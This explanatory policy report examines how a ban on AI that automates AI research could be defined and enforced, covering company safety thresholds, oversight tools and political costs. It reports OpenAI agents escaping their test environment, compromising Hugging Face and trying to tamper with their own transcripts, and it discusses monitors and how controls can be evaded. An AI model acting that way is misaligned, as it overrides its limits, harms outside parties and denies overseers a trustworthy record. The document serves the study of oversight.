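The Sanders-Casar bill, by contrast, would block OpenAI's 2028 goal of an automated AI researcher, however closely people supervised the system. The bill covers AI with the capacity to automate AI research, which an automated AI researcher would have almost by definition.

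### How the drafters might answer

Supporters of a flat ban could accept that it would stop work that is now routine. They could argue that if this work is leading to systems that nobody can control, its spread to every large developer is a reason to act sooner. They could also soften the rule by exempting compilers and other older tools, giving companies a year to adjust, or allowing small improvements. Allowing small improvements would be risky because a company could make a great deal of progress through them alone. Anthropic argues that AI advances mostly through many modest steps.

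The scientists who met in Beijing could answer that they wrote a principle for governments to turn into law, and that "explicit" already excludes blanket approval. A legislature could require a named person to approve each change before it enters a training run and to be able to explain what the change does. That would make the exception much harder to abuse, but it would also bring back the 133 hours of checking. Companies would complain that the law removed most of the benefit of automation. Supporters might reply that slower research is acceptable if it means people still understand the research.

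Sanders and Casar have a reasonable argument for regulating capacity. A regulator can test what a system can do before anything goes wrong, whereas a rule about use might be enforced too late if a company secretly let its AI build a successor. Experts at the new department could also decide what "greatly accelerate" means. But unless the ban on precursors waited for their decision, companies would have to guess which systems it covered, and a reckless guess could be punished with prison.

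Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The list of precursors would probably not cover a specialised model that predicts how a drug binds to a protein, but it would be more likely to cover a general model that writes software. A research scientist at a frontier developer told Field and colleagues that a model that is really good at coding "is almost already very good" at machine-learning research. If so, Congress could not ban the capacity to automate AI research without also banning the best coding tools, even for programmers who have never trained a model.

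## Do the developers' own safety rules limit automated AI research?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists AI that improves AI among three kinds of capability that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The other two are help with biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks. The document is a safety framework, a published policy that names dangerous capability levels and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar policies, which also name automated AI research as a danger. All three companies are trying to automate AI research or already partly do so.

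### What the thresholds are

| Threshold | When a model reaches it | What the company should then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | It helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Meet the framework's High standard of security |
| OpenAI, Critical | It can fully automate AI research | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
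| Anthropic, Automated R&D | It could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, or AI has doubled the pace of progress | Carry out a list of security, monitoring and alignment measures, and publish a risk report |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Its use has substantially sped up AI progress | Tighten security, and review safety before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | It can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same, with still tighter security |

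The Google DeepMind rows follow the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

OpenAI gives two signs that a model is Critical, and either is enough. The early sign is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The late sign is that a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024 (four weeks, for example), and that this pace lasts for several months. At that speed, a company that waited three months to be sure of the trend would have built about three new generations. The early sign therefore matters much more, but it is also vaguer. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique published in May 2026, points out that AI already outperforms people at some narrow research tasks, and that the framework has no criterion for when this becomes "superhuman" research in general.

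OpenAI's goal for March 2028 probably falls between the two levels. An automated AI researcher about as good as OpenAI's staff would be well past High but not obviously superhuman, so the framework would require only good security. If the system were better than the staff, the framework would require OpenAI to stop.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), most recently revised in July, sets the company's threshold. It is met if models could replace the research staff for no more than about five times the cost, or if the rate of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two normally would. For the second test, it must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. If models normally become 9 times better in a year, counting both extra computing power and better algorithms, a doubled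 rate would make them 81 times better (9 × 9). That is far harder than doubling what researchers produce, so the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported in March doesn't establish that the rate of progress has doubled.

Anthropic's threshold, a doubling, is much lower than OpenAI's fivefold speedup, but the consequence is weaker because none of the measures Anthropic attaches to it requires the company to stop. These measures include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development that other AI systems check for problems, and systematic tests of Claude's behaviour.

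### Where OpenAI's intern would fall

An intern sounds junior to a mid-career engineer, and OpenAI's agents need more help on longer tasks than most managers would accept from an experienced engineer. But the High threshold concerns the model's total effect on research rather than its skill at any one task, and many mediocre assistants could together have the same effect as one good one. The intern seems close enough to the High threshold that OpenAI should say whether it qualifies. OpenAI's September announcement of the intern discusses the framework's cybersecurity threshold but not its self-improvement threshold.

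If a model already rates High for cybersecurity, OpenAI could declare that it had also reached High for self-improvement, the lower threshold, without adding any safeguards. High self-improvement requires only the High standard of security, which a model rated High for cybersecurity already needs. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity by July, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic used to have a lower threshold that resembled the intern even more closely. In March 2025 it split its threshold for AI research into two levels, and a model would reach the lower one by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks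 later it published a complete rewrite of the policy that no longer included the entry-level threshold.

Removing the old threshold weakened Anthropic's commitments less than the timing suggests. The threshold would have required the company to argue that it had dealt with the main risks from a misaligned model, and Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The new policy keeps a version of that analysis, but it no longer sets a fixed point at which the company must admit that its models can do a junior researcher's job. Anthropic concedes in the current policy that "it may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds with milder requirements.

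### How Anthropic reworded the upper threshold

Anthropic has since narrowed the upper threshold twice. The February version set the threshold at compressing two years of AI progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities overall. Anthropic called this a clarification, which seems fair, but the change also ruled out the reading that would have made the threshold easier to meet.

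The July change was more substantial. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual speed because good ideas were running out, but AI tools kept it at that usual speed. The tools would have doubled the pace compared with a world without them, but an outsider would see no change. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because a steady trend gives no particular reason to expect an explosion. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic's argument is reasonable if the purpose is to detect runaway progress, but people could still lose track of research done mostly by AI, even if it moved at the old speed.

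OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, covered self-improvement under the broad heading "model autonomy", along with a model's ability to copy itself and survive without people. By contrast, its April 2025 revision made self-improvement a category of its own, on the grounds that a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration was a distinct danger. The change gave outsiders a definite standard to hold OpenAI to. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, however, AI Lab Watch judged the new document clearer than the old one but still not "much of a commitment".

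### What the companies say about their latest models

No developer has announced that a model crossed its upper threshold for AI research. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google DeepMind listed both of its levels as not reached for Gemini 4 Argon. FutureSearch put the chance that Google DeepMind reports a crossing before the end of 2027 at about 31%.

Anthropic has repeatedly reached the same conclusion in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. In June, it judged Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers and on the expected trend. In July, it found that Opus 5 "does not cross" the threshold and was not close to replacing its researchers. It described Mythos 5.1 in similar terms in September.

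Models seem a long way from meeting the test of replacing the staff. METR (2026) examined Mythos 5.2 before its November release and thought it was a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

The doubling test is much closer to being met. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that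 catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's longer assessment of Anthropic doesn't settle whether the threshold of 2 has been reached either. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate of progress, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

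The remaining conditions look easier to satisfy. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. When Anthropic again declined to declare the threshold crossed for Mythos 5.2, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objected strongly, citing METR's figure of 1.9, though it accepted the company's judgements on biology and misalignment. Since the evidence would support either conclusion, whether the threshold is declared crossed depends on who makes the judgement.

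### The pause of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. This pause is the only clear case of a frontier developer publicly stopping part of its own training over safety.

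The pause had a real effect on research, though it was partial. Some research resumed under tighter controls, and researchers found other uses for many of the chips. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports "great cost and delays" to the company's research. At the time, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI had also extended its monitoring, which required roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, staff are expected to pause the activity. This stopping rule is more usable than anything in the framework's section on self-improvement.

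The framework does not appear to have caused the pause. OpenAI began restricting its training systems on 20 July, after discovering the compromise. It did not announce until 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Fortune had already reported in late July that outside experts were asking whether the incident meant OpenAI had crossed the Critical threshold. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that if it hadn't, OpenAI should explain the threshold to the public much better. The episode also concerned only cybersecurity, and OpenAI has never paused because its models were getting too good at AI research.

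OpenAI's handling of Astra is still informative, because the framework has the same rule for a model that is Critical in cybersecurity as for one that can fully automate research. OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It moved Astra into its most secure research environments and kept many jobs paused, but let some training continue where it met the new requirements. OpenAI could defend this by saying that it had only failed to rule out Critical capability, or that the new requirements were the safeguards the framework called for. Both defences are plausible, and OpenAI didn't need anyone else to accept them.

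### A conditional ban, or permission to proceed?

A supporter of a ban might see these policies as a draft of one. OpenAI has written that fully automated AI research is too dangerous to develop further without safeguards, which the company has not yet specified. A law with the same wording would be a conditional ban on such research, and OpenAI could hardly call the idea absurd. Legislators have borrowed from company policies before. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

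So far, however, the laws have adopted little of the material on self-improvement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets the Californian law and the EU's code of practice, has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It has no separate tiers for self-improvement, although those for loss of control could cover part of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues found that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify what companies must report about it.

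A sceptic would call the frameworks permissions, because each one mostly describes the conditions under which the developer may continue its work. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it says so publicly, judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise and stays more protective than the competitor. OpenAI also expects to update the framework before any of its models becomes Critical, so the current halt requirement may have changed by then. According to the May critique, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 safety document that no outside organisation had tested.

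Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Since February 2026 it has committed to delay for safety in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and no competitor will soon have a comparable model. In the second, every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures, which Anthropic would then have to match. Neither covers the situation that people worried about a race have most in mind, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it has not promised to.

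Anthropic's reason for the change is that if careful companies stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change on the day it came out, adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the old version had only given some people the impression that the company had irrevocably committed itself. That is accurate, but sceptics make nearly the same point when they argue that a developer's own rules don't bind it because it can revise them.

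Anthropic's policy requires an outside review if a model crosses the research threshold and the company has withheld important parts of its risk report. Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks of access without having declared that any model had crossed the threshold. METR published a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic's own, but most of METR's best evidence was redacted.

On balance, the sceptic describes the current policies more accurately. OpenAI's Critical level is the only research threshold at either company that requires it to stop regardless of what its competitors do, and OpenAI can decide when a model has reached that level, what would satisfy its requirements and whether to rewrite them first. But most of these weaknesses exist because the policies are voluntary, and a law could remove them. Anthropic's objection to stopping alone would be much weaker if its competitors had to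 stop too, and its policy says that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments.

The developers' thresholds might be worth borrowing for legislation. The Sanders-Casar bill leaves "greatly accelerate" undefined, and Anthropic's threshold of a doubling would put a number on it. Congress would then have to fix the baseline and the method of measurement in advance, and have someone with access to the company's records do the measuring. Otherwise, a developer facing a ban at a twofold acceleration could choose an analysis that gives a factor of 1.4.

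## Could a ban be enforced on companies that already work this way?

A government could probably enforce some limits on automated AI research against the few companies at the frontier, since an inspector can count chips or check whether a person approved a new model. A flat ban on AI that improves AI would be the hardest to enforce. The inspector would have to work out whether an AI system had helped with a particular improvement, at a company whose staff use AI for almost everything.

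### One tool, many uses

By August 2026, Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of Anthropic's R&D work, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Product engineers, safety researchers and customers use Claude too. One person might have an agent repair a billing page and a training script on the same day. Unless Congress wanted to outlaw coding agents altogether, its ban would have to cover the work on the training script but not the work on the billing page.

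Some jobs belong to several categories. When Anthropic's automated code reviewer catches a bug in training code, it makes the company's systems safer and probably improves the next model. The Claude agents that worked on weak supervision were doing alignment research, but a method for getting good results from a strong model with poor supervision could also help a company train a more capable one. An exemption for safety research would therefore allow much ordinary model development, and companies would have an incentive to call their work safety research.

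Legislators could avoid much of this problem by regulating where agents work instead of what the work is for. A law could bar agents from the code and chips that a company uses to train frontier models, and allow them everywhere else. Companies already decide what their agents may access, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies track AI permission lists, which an inspector could read. In August, OpenAI required its strictest security safeguards for "workloads involving Astra", so a developer can evidently sort its computing jobs by the model they use.

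Such a rule would still have a loophole, because some code is used both to serve customers and to train models. Much of reinforcement learning consists of producing answers, so code that answers customers faster can also speed up training. An agent could lawfully improve the customer version, and an engineer could then copy the improvement into the training system. Congress could forbid the copying, but inspectors would then have to trace where each improvement came from.

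### Systems that stay inside the company

Rules that apply only to released models do not cover AI systems that do research inside a company. *Comprehension Audits* points out that developers used Mythos and GPT-6 Astra internally before releasing them, and that recent high-profile incidents involved unreleased models.

The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed gave two main reasons for keeping such a system private. In 12 of the 25 interviews, they said that selling it could speed up competitors. In ten, they said that chips serving customers can't also run experiments. A former researcher at a frontier developer suggested that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If that is roughly right, a company short of chips would do better to use the system than to sell it. In ten interviews, researchers also mentioned pressure to sell, because developers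 need revenue to keep their investors happy.

A law can cover internal use, as the Sanders-Casar bill does. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments consider having independent testers evaluate AI systems before a company deploys them internally. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that the UK AI Security Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology already evaluate capabilities related to autonomous AI research.

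It would be harder to say when internal use begins. A model goes through many intermediate versions during training, and a researcher might try one on real work at any time. The law would have to define the start as a specific event, such as the first time a model gets permission to change training code.

Regulators would also get some help from employees. Several interviewed researchers expected insiders to leak important milestones, and a company would struggle to keep hundreds of people quiet about a system they used every day. Stan reports that Khanna's planned bill would add criminal penalties, which might make staff more willing to refuse unlawful work but might also make those who had already taken part less willing to talk.

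### When OpenAI restricted one model

OpenAI has published unusually good evidence on what researchers do when they lose access to a model. On 7 August 2026, it confined Astra to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI reported that this increase made up for about 85% of the drop.

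Those three figures are enough to estimate the effect on the total. Suppose Astra-class work used 100 units of computing before the restriction. It then lost 59.2 units, and other models gained 85% of that, or about 50.3 units. If that was a 17.2% increase, the other models must have used about 293 units before (50.3 ÷ 0.172).

| | Before the restriction | A week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
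| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 | −59% |
| Other models | 293 | 343 | +17% |
| Total | 393 | 384 | −2% |

A restriction that cut work on the most advanced model by more than half therefore reduced total computing use by only about 2%. This is an inference from rounded figures, but the rounding makes little difference. If the other models had made up for 80% of the drop instead of 85%, the total would have fallen by about 3%. If they had made up for 90%, it would have fallen by about 1%.

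The figures cover only one week, and only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed. The 59.2% is a poor measure of how much ordinary research stopped, because Astra's use had already fallen in July and most of its remaining computing went to runs for testing new safety and security measures. Computing use also isn't the same as progress, since an experiment on an older model may teach researchers less about the next one. OpenAI reported serious costs and delays.

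A ban on one class of model could move research to other models without reducing it much. Howard's proposal, for example, would bar the leading laboratory from using its top-ranked model for frontier research. The laboratory could switch to its second-best model, which might be nearly as good.

In an earlier restriction, on 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service that its training depended on. Containers are sealed-off software environments in which agents can run code. Switching to another model didn't help, so computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. A regulator who wanted to reduce research would do better to restrict something that all the models need, such as a shared service or chips.

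OpenAI concluded that computing power "remains valuable and flexible" under new controls, and that debates about pacing should consider how best to use any that the controls free up. A law could require companies to use this freed computing power for safety research or for serving customers. Inspectors would then need to tell safety research from other research, which is difficult for the reasons above.

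### Where the line should go

A ban also needs a threshold, and specialists haven't agreed on one. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, started a project on self-improving AI in 2026 with an $875,000 grant, saying there are "no agreed-upon signals" for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson, the institute's director for AI security research, examines how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement.

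Field and colleagues asked their interviewees about this directly. They found the researchers through publications, conference workshops and personal recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked for a frontier developer, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and ended with questions about risks and possible red lines. Field sorted the answers into themes, and Claude classified people's positions for the study's charts.

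*Comprehension Audits* counts 14 of the 25 in one of those charts as ranking automated AI research a serious or primary risk, while Field and colleagues report that 20 named it among the most severe and urgent risks. The descriptions differ, and much may depend on how Claude or Field read an ambiguous answer, so "more than half" is probably safer than either number.

Even supporters of red lines saw problems with them. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion. If Congress banned any system that scored above 80% on a research benchmark, inspectors could easily apply the rule, but a company could stay at 79% while automating everything the benchmark left out. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" would describe the danger more accurately, but nobody would know how to measure it.

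Interviewees also worried about verification. A researcher at a frontier developer called it "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Others worried that a limit would be set so early that it blocked useful work or so late that it was useless. Five interviewees clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often without being asked.

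These are serious objections, but the interviews are more than a year old. At the time, a typical agent could complete a software task of an hour or two, so the researchers were discussing something further off than it is now.

Laws often use crude lines, though, and a crude line has some advantages. A former frontier researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Everyone can see where the line is, and a company can't argue its way past it. Congress could also make the consequences milder near the threshold, such as an inspection and a delay of a few weeks, so that a badly placed line wouldn't send anyone to prison, as it could under a criminal ban. The regulator could then move the line as models changed, and would probably have to do so often, since Anthropic's own entry-level threshold for automated research lasted less than a year.

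### Rivals abroad and hidden training runs

Anthropic wrote in June that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Satellites can find a silo because it takes a lot of digging, stays in one place and has only one purpose. A training run takes place inside a building full of chips, which would look much the same from above if the chips were answering customers' questions or modelling the weather.

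Anthropic distinguishes between detecting a violation and verifying that everyone is complying. Detection is the lower standard, but even that is much harder for AI than for other technologies. Anthropic notes that countries have solved hard problems of this kind before, as with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but that such systems took decades to build. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, similarly thought that arms control for AI might be imperative but would be difficult to achieve.

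A ban on self-improvement would be harder to verify abroad than a limit on training runs. A frontier training run needs a large number of chips for weeks or months. An agent rewriting a training program might need only a few, and its work would look like any other programming to anyone outside the company.

Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) argue in *How to govern self-improving AI* that a moratorium works only if every leading developer in every major jurisdiction joins it and a verification system supports it. They don't expect such an agreement. That is a good reason to doubt that one country's ban would stop self-improving AI worldwide, but a weaker reason to doubt that a country could enforce a ban on its own companies, because American inspectors can enter an American data centre whatever happens in China. The companies' competitive reasons for resisting such a law are a separate matter.

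Governments could make an international ban more practical by funding verification tools before they need them. Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend research into how to verify agreements, along with smaller steps such as sharing incident reports. Countries that already share these reports would at least have some experience of checking one another's claims.

### Why regulators would have something to work with

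A regulator would have few companies to oversee. Field and colleagues defined the frontier as five companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The regulator would have to add Chinese developers and well-funded start-ups such as Discovery Loop, but it could still identify every important company, while tax authorities and food inspectors deal with millions.

These companies also depend on very large data centres. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes this dependence as complicating any effort to monitor or enforce a slowdown, and it does, because one data centre may hold many kinds of work for many customers. But a large data centre needs planning permission, huge amounts of electricity and chips from a few manufacturers, so a regulator can find it without the company's help, unlike a researcher's unpublished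 idea.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that AI systems produce extensive logs, written reasoning and other intermediate outputs, which make their work easier to audit than the same work by a person. A company can also continuously monitor everything an agent types, while few employees would accept such monitoring of themselves. In this respect, a ban on AI-run research would be easier to police than MIRI's proposed ban on all research toward superintelligence, because inspectors would rarely find such a complete record of a human researcher's work.

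But the company keeps those logs and could delete them. The agents may also interfere. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts during the Hugging Face incident. Regulators would want copies stored where neither the company nor its agents could reach them. They would also need AI systems to help read the logs, since no human team could get through the output of thousands of agents.

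The developers' public statements would also help regulators. OpenAI has announced what it wants to build and when, so a regulator would know to examine its research systems well before March 2028. A ban might persuade companies to stop making such announcements, but regulators could still use the existing ones.

### Tools that enforce a ban and tools that inform one

In 2026, researchers proposed several ways to oversee automated research. Most would give a government information about the research, and a few would let someone stop it.

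Compulsory reporting is the mildest option. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that companies report standard measures to governments and outside auditors, including the share of research contributions that AI produces, how they divide their computing power, and incidents involving internal systems. OpenAI has already asked for such a rule. Reporting would give legislators the figures they need to set a threshold, but a company could report a rapid acceleration and carry on.

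Auditors inside companies would see more. Chan, Winter and colleagues compare them to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors and to federal bank supervisors. *Comprehension Audits* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to giving such auditors meaningful access. Much depends on the terms. Anthropic could redact METR's evidence, and Salvaggio describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors. An auditor with a legal right to enter, independent funding and the power to report directly to a regulator would be in a stronger position, but could still only observe unless the law also allowed someone to act on the findings.

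Checks before a company uses a model internally can enforce a limit if outside testers have to approve the model. If the testers find that it can run whole research projects, the company has to wait or restrict it. If the testers only publish their opinion, the company can still use the model, so the check is another form of reporting.

#### How a comprehension audit would work

The comprehension audit, which Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield proposed in October, tests people instead of models. An auditor picks a piece of research, such as a faster training program that an agent wrote, and calls in the staff responsible for it, with too little notice for them to learn the material beforehand. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, they have to explain without help from AI how the program works, why they chose that design and how it might fail. They don't have to explain why the resulting model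 behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully do that.

The auditor then grades the staff's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the staff stop developing that piece of work, and the company pauses all releases, including internal ones, of any system that depends on it, until the staff can show that they understand it. A team that keeps failing loses its authority to release anything. Staff can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place in the meantime.

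The company wouldn't have to sit through an audit of everything. If staff don't understand a share *f* of their contributions, then *n* random audits will find at least one failure with probability:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a company understands three quarters of its work, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If it understands 95%, the same chance requires 90 audits. The method is therefore good at revealing that a company has broadly lost track of its research, but much worse at finding a single important change that the company doesn't understand.

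Some staff show signs of losing track of their code. *Comprehension Audits* quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". He might still understand what the code does, and an audit would show whether he does.

A comprehension audit wouldn't enforce a ban on AI that improves AI, because a company would pass as long as its staff could explain the program, even if an agent had written all of it. The audit could enforce the Beijing red line, though. Bodkin and his co-authors argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless, and their method would make it risky for an engineer to approve 800 changes in an afternoon without reading them.

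#### A gateway that outsiders control

Ginns and colleagues propose a more elaborate system for limiting what agents can do alone. A research agent would work in a closed environment and could act only through a gateway, ordinary software that records every action and can block it. Routine work would go ahead at full speed. Changing the training process, changing the tests for the next model, or creating any successor would require a written case and a person's approval.

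Monitoring systems, one of them from a different AI company, could freeze the work immediately, and only a person from an outside panel could release the freeze. Ginns and colleagues tried the design on paper against five hypothetical incidents and found it would have stopped three before they took effect. That is encouraging for an untested design, but two out of five is a lot to miss if the danger is a system nobody can control. A developer would also have to let a competitor's model monitor some of its most secret research, which it probably wouldn't do unless the law required it.

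| Tool | What a government gets | Does it enforce a limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting | Regular figures on automation and speed | No, it only informs one |
| Auditors inside companies | First-hand knowledge of the research | Only if the law lets someone act on their findings |
| Checks before internal use | Test results before staff rely on a model | Yes, if the company must wait for approval |
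| Comprehension audits | Evidence of whether staff understand the work | Yes, but the limit is on poorly understood work |
| Gateway and outside panel | A record outside the company and the power to freeze work | Yes, on what agents may do without people |

Any power to stop research could be misused. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed rule to slow every company except one it favoured. A legal power to "pause unsafe research" with no further criteria would make this easy. A published threshold and a right of appeal would make it harder, but companies could then look for ways around the fixed threshold.

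### A full ban, a cap on autonomy and a cap on computing power

A legislature could ban automated research entirely, limit how much agents do without people, or limit the chips available for it.

| | Full ban on AI improving AI | Cap on autonomy | Cap on computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an inspector must establish | That no AI system helped improve a model | That a person approved and understood the steps named in the law | How many chips did the work, and for how long |
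| Evidence needed | Complete logs from every team, and the origin of each improvement | Agents' logs, permission lists, signed approvals and interviews with staff | Chip purchases, electricity use and records of computing jobs |
| Easiest way around it | Copy improvements from permitted work | Approve without reading | Find more efficient methods, or use undeclared chips |
| Effect on current practice | Ends most of it | Leaves most of it, with more checking | Leaves it, on a smaller scale |

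Inspectors could prove that a company broke the full ban by finding an agent's changes in its training code. Confirming compliance would be harder, because inspectors who find no such changes may have missed them. The ban would still have some effect, because large companies with cautious lawyers tend to obey even laws that are hard to enforce. They would probably stop the obvious uses and dispute whether the ban covers the rest.

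A cap on computing power requires much less work from inspectors, and it would deal with the substitution at OpenAI. If the law had limited the company's reinforcement learning to 350 units, total use would have had to fall by 11%, whichever models the researchers chose. A cap on single training runs would be weaker because, as Chan, Winter and colleagues point out, a company may be able to keep improving one model after its main training without starting another long run.

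*Comprehension Audits* describes a plan by Lifland and colleagues that would cap the computing power used for research into new capabilities and make companies wait before using a new model for AI research. The waiting period would be fairly simple to check. To enforce the cap, inspectors would need to separate capabilities research from safety research and from serving customers. Tools with many uses pose the same problem, although computing jobs are easier to sort than the tasks in an engineer's day. Any such cap would also limit human researchers as much as AI ones.

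A cap on autonomy most directly addresses the fear of AI research that runs without people. It is also easier to enforce than it sounds, because inspectors can concentrate on a few events, especially when a company starts using a new model to build the next one. These events are currently months apart. If they happened every few weeks, the person who signs off on each model would have less time to understand it, even as the models became harder to understand. The law would then have to set a minimum time between generations to keep the sign-off from becoming a formality.

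## What would a ban cost politically, and who would oppose or support it?

Investors would probably fight a ban harder than engineers would, because many investors expect AI that improves AI to make today's spending pay off. A ban has supporters on both the American left and right, but people who want to ban superintelligence may not want to ban an agent that rewrites training code.

### Self-improvement as a reason to spend

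On 1 August 2026 Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, told a summit at the University of California, Berkeley that recursive self-improvement was a "key part of the investment thesis" for AI, The Information reported. He also admitted that AI revenues "don't sustain the capital expenditures we're making so far", according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*. He warned of an "air pocket", in which companies spend the money but the revenue never arrives. His remark about revenue is more believable than his remark about the investment thesis, because his job includes defending the spending, which gives him a reason to describe large potential returns but not to admit that revenue falls short.

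Sekhon called the build-out "the biggest scientific bet our civilization has ever made" (transcribed by Lightsource, 2026). He said that only the railways had cost more, and that people already knew how to build railways. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘Bigger than a Breadbox’ in AI. Capex, Gemini & DeepSeek. ARD #170*, a Brookings Institution study puts AI ahead of even the railways, at least on paper. 鲍 reported in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that Sekhon thought current systems were far from full self-improvement but would probably get there within a few years. Oriol Vinyals, who soon afterwards left Google to help found Discovery Loop, and OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba both told the summit that full self-improvement could happen in 2027 or 2028.

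S&P Global (2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, expects capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026. About 60% will go on servers and the rest on data centres and networking equipment. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports another $1.08 trillion of commitments in Alphabet's accounts, extending past 2031, though not all of that is necessarily for AI.

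OpenAI has no search business to fall back on. In July it told a prospective partner that it would spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). It expected revenue to grow by about 77% a year, from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. If a ban cut that growth to 40% a year, OpenAI would take in about $138 billion in 2030. The 40% is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much of the growth depends on automated research. But OpenAI has little room for a revenue shortfall. In the third quarter of 2026 it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

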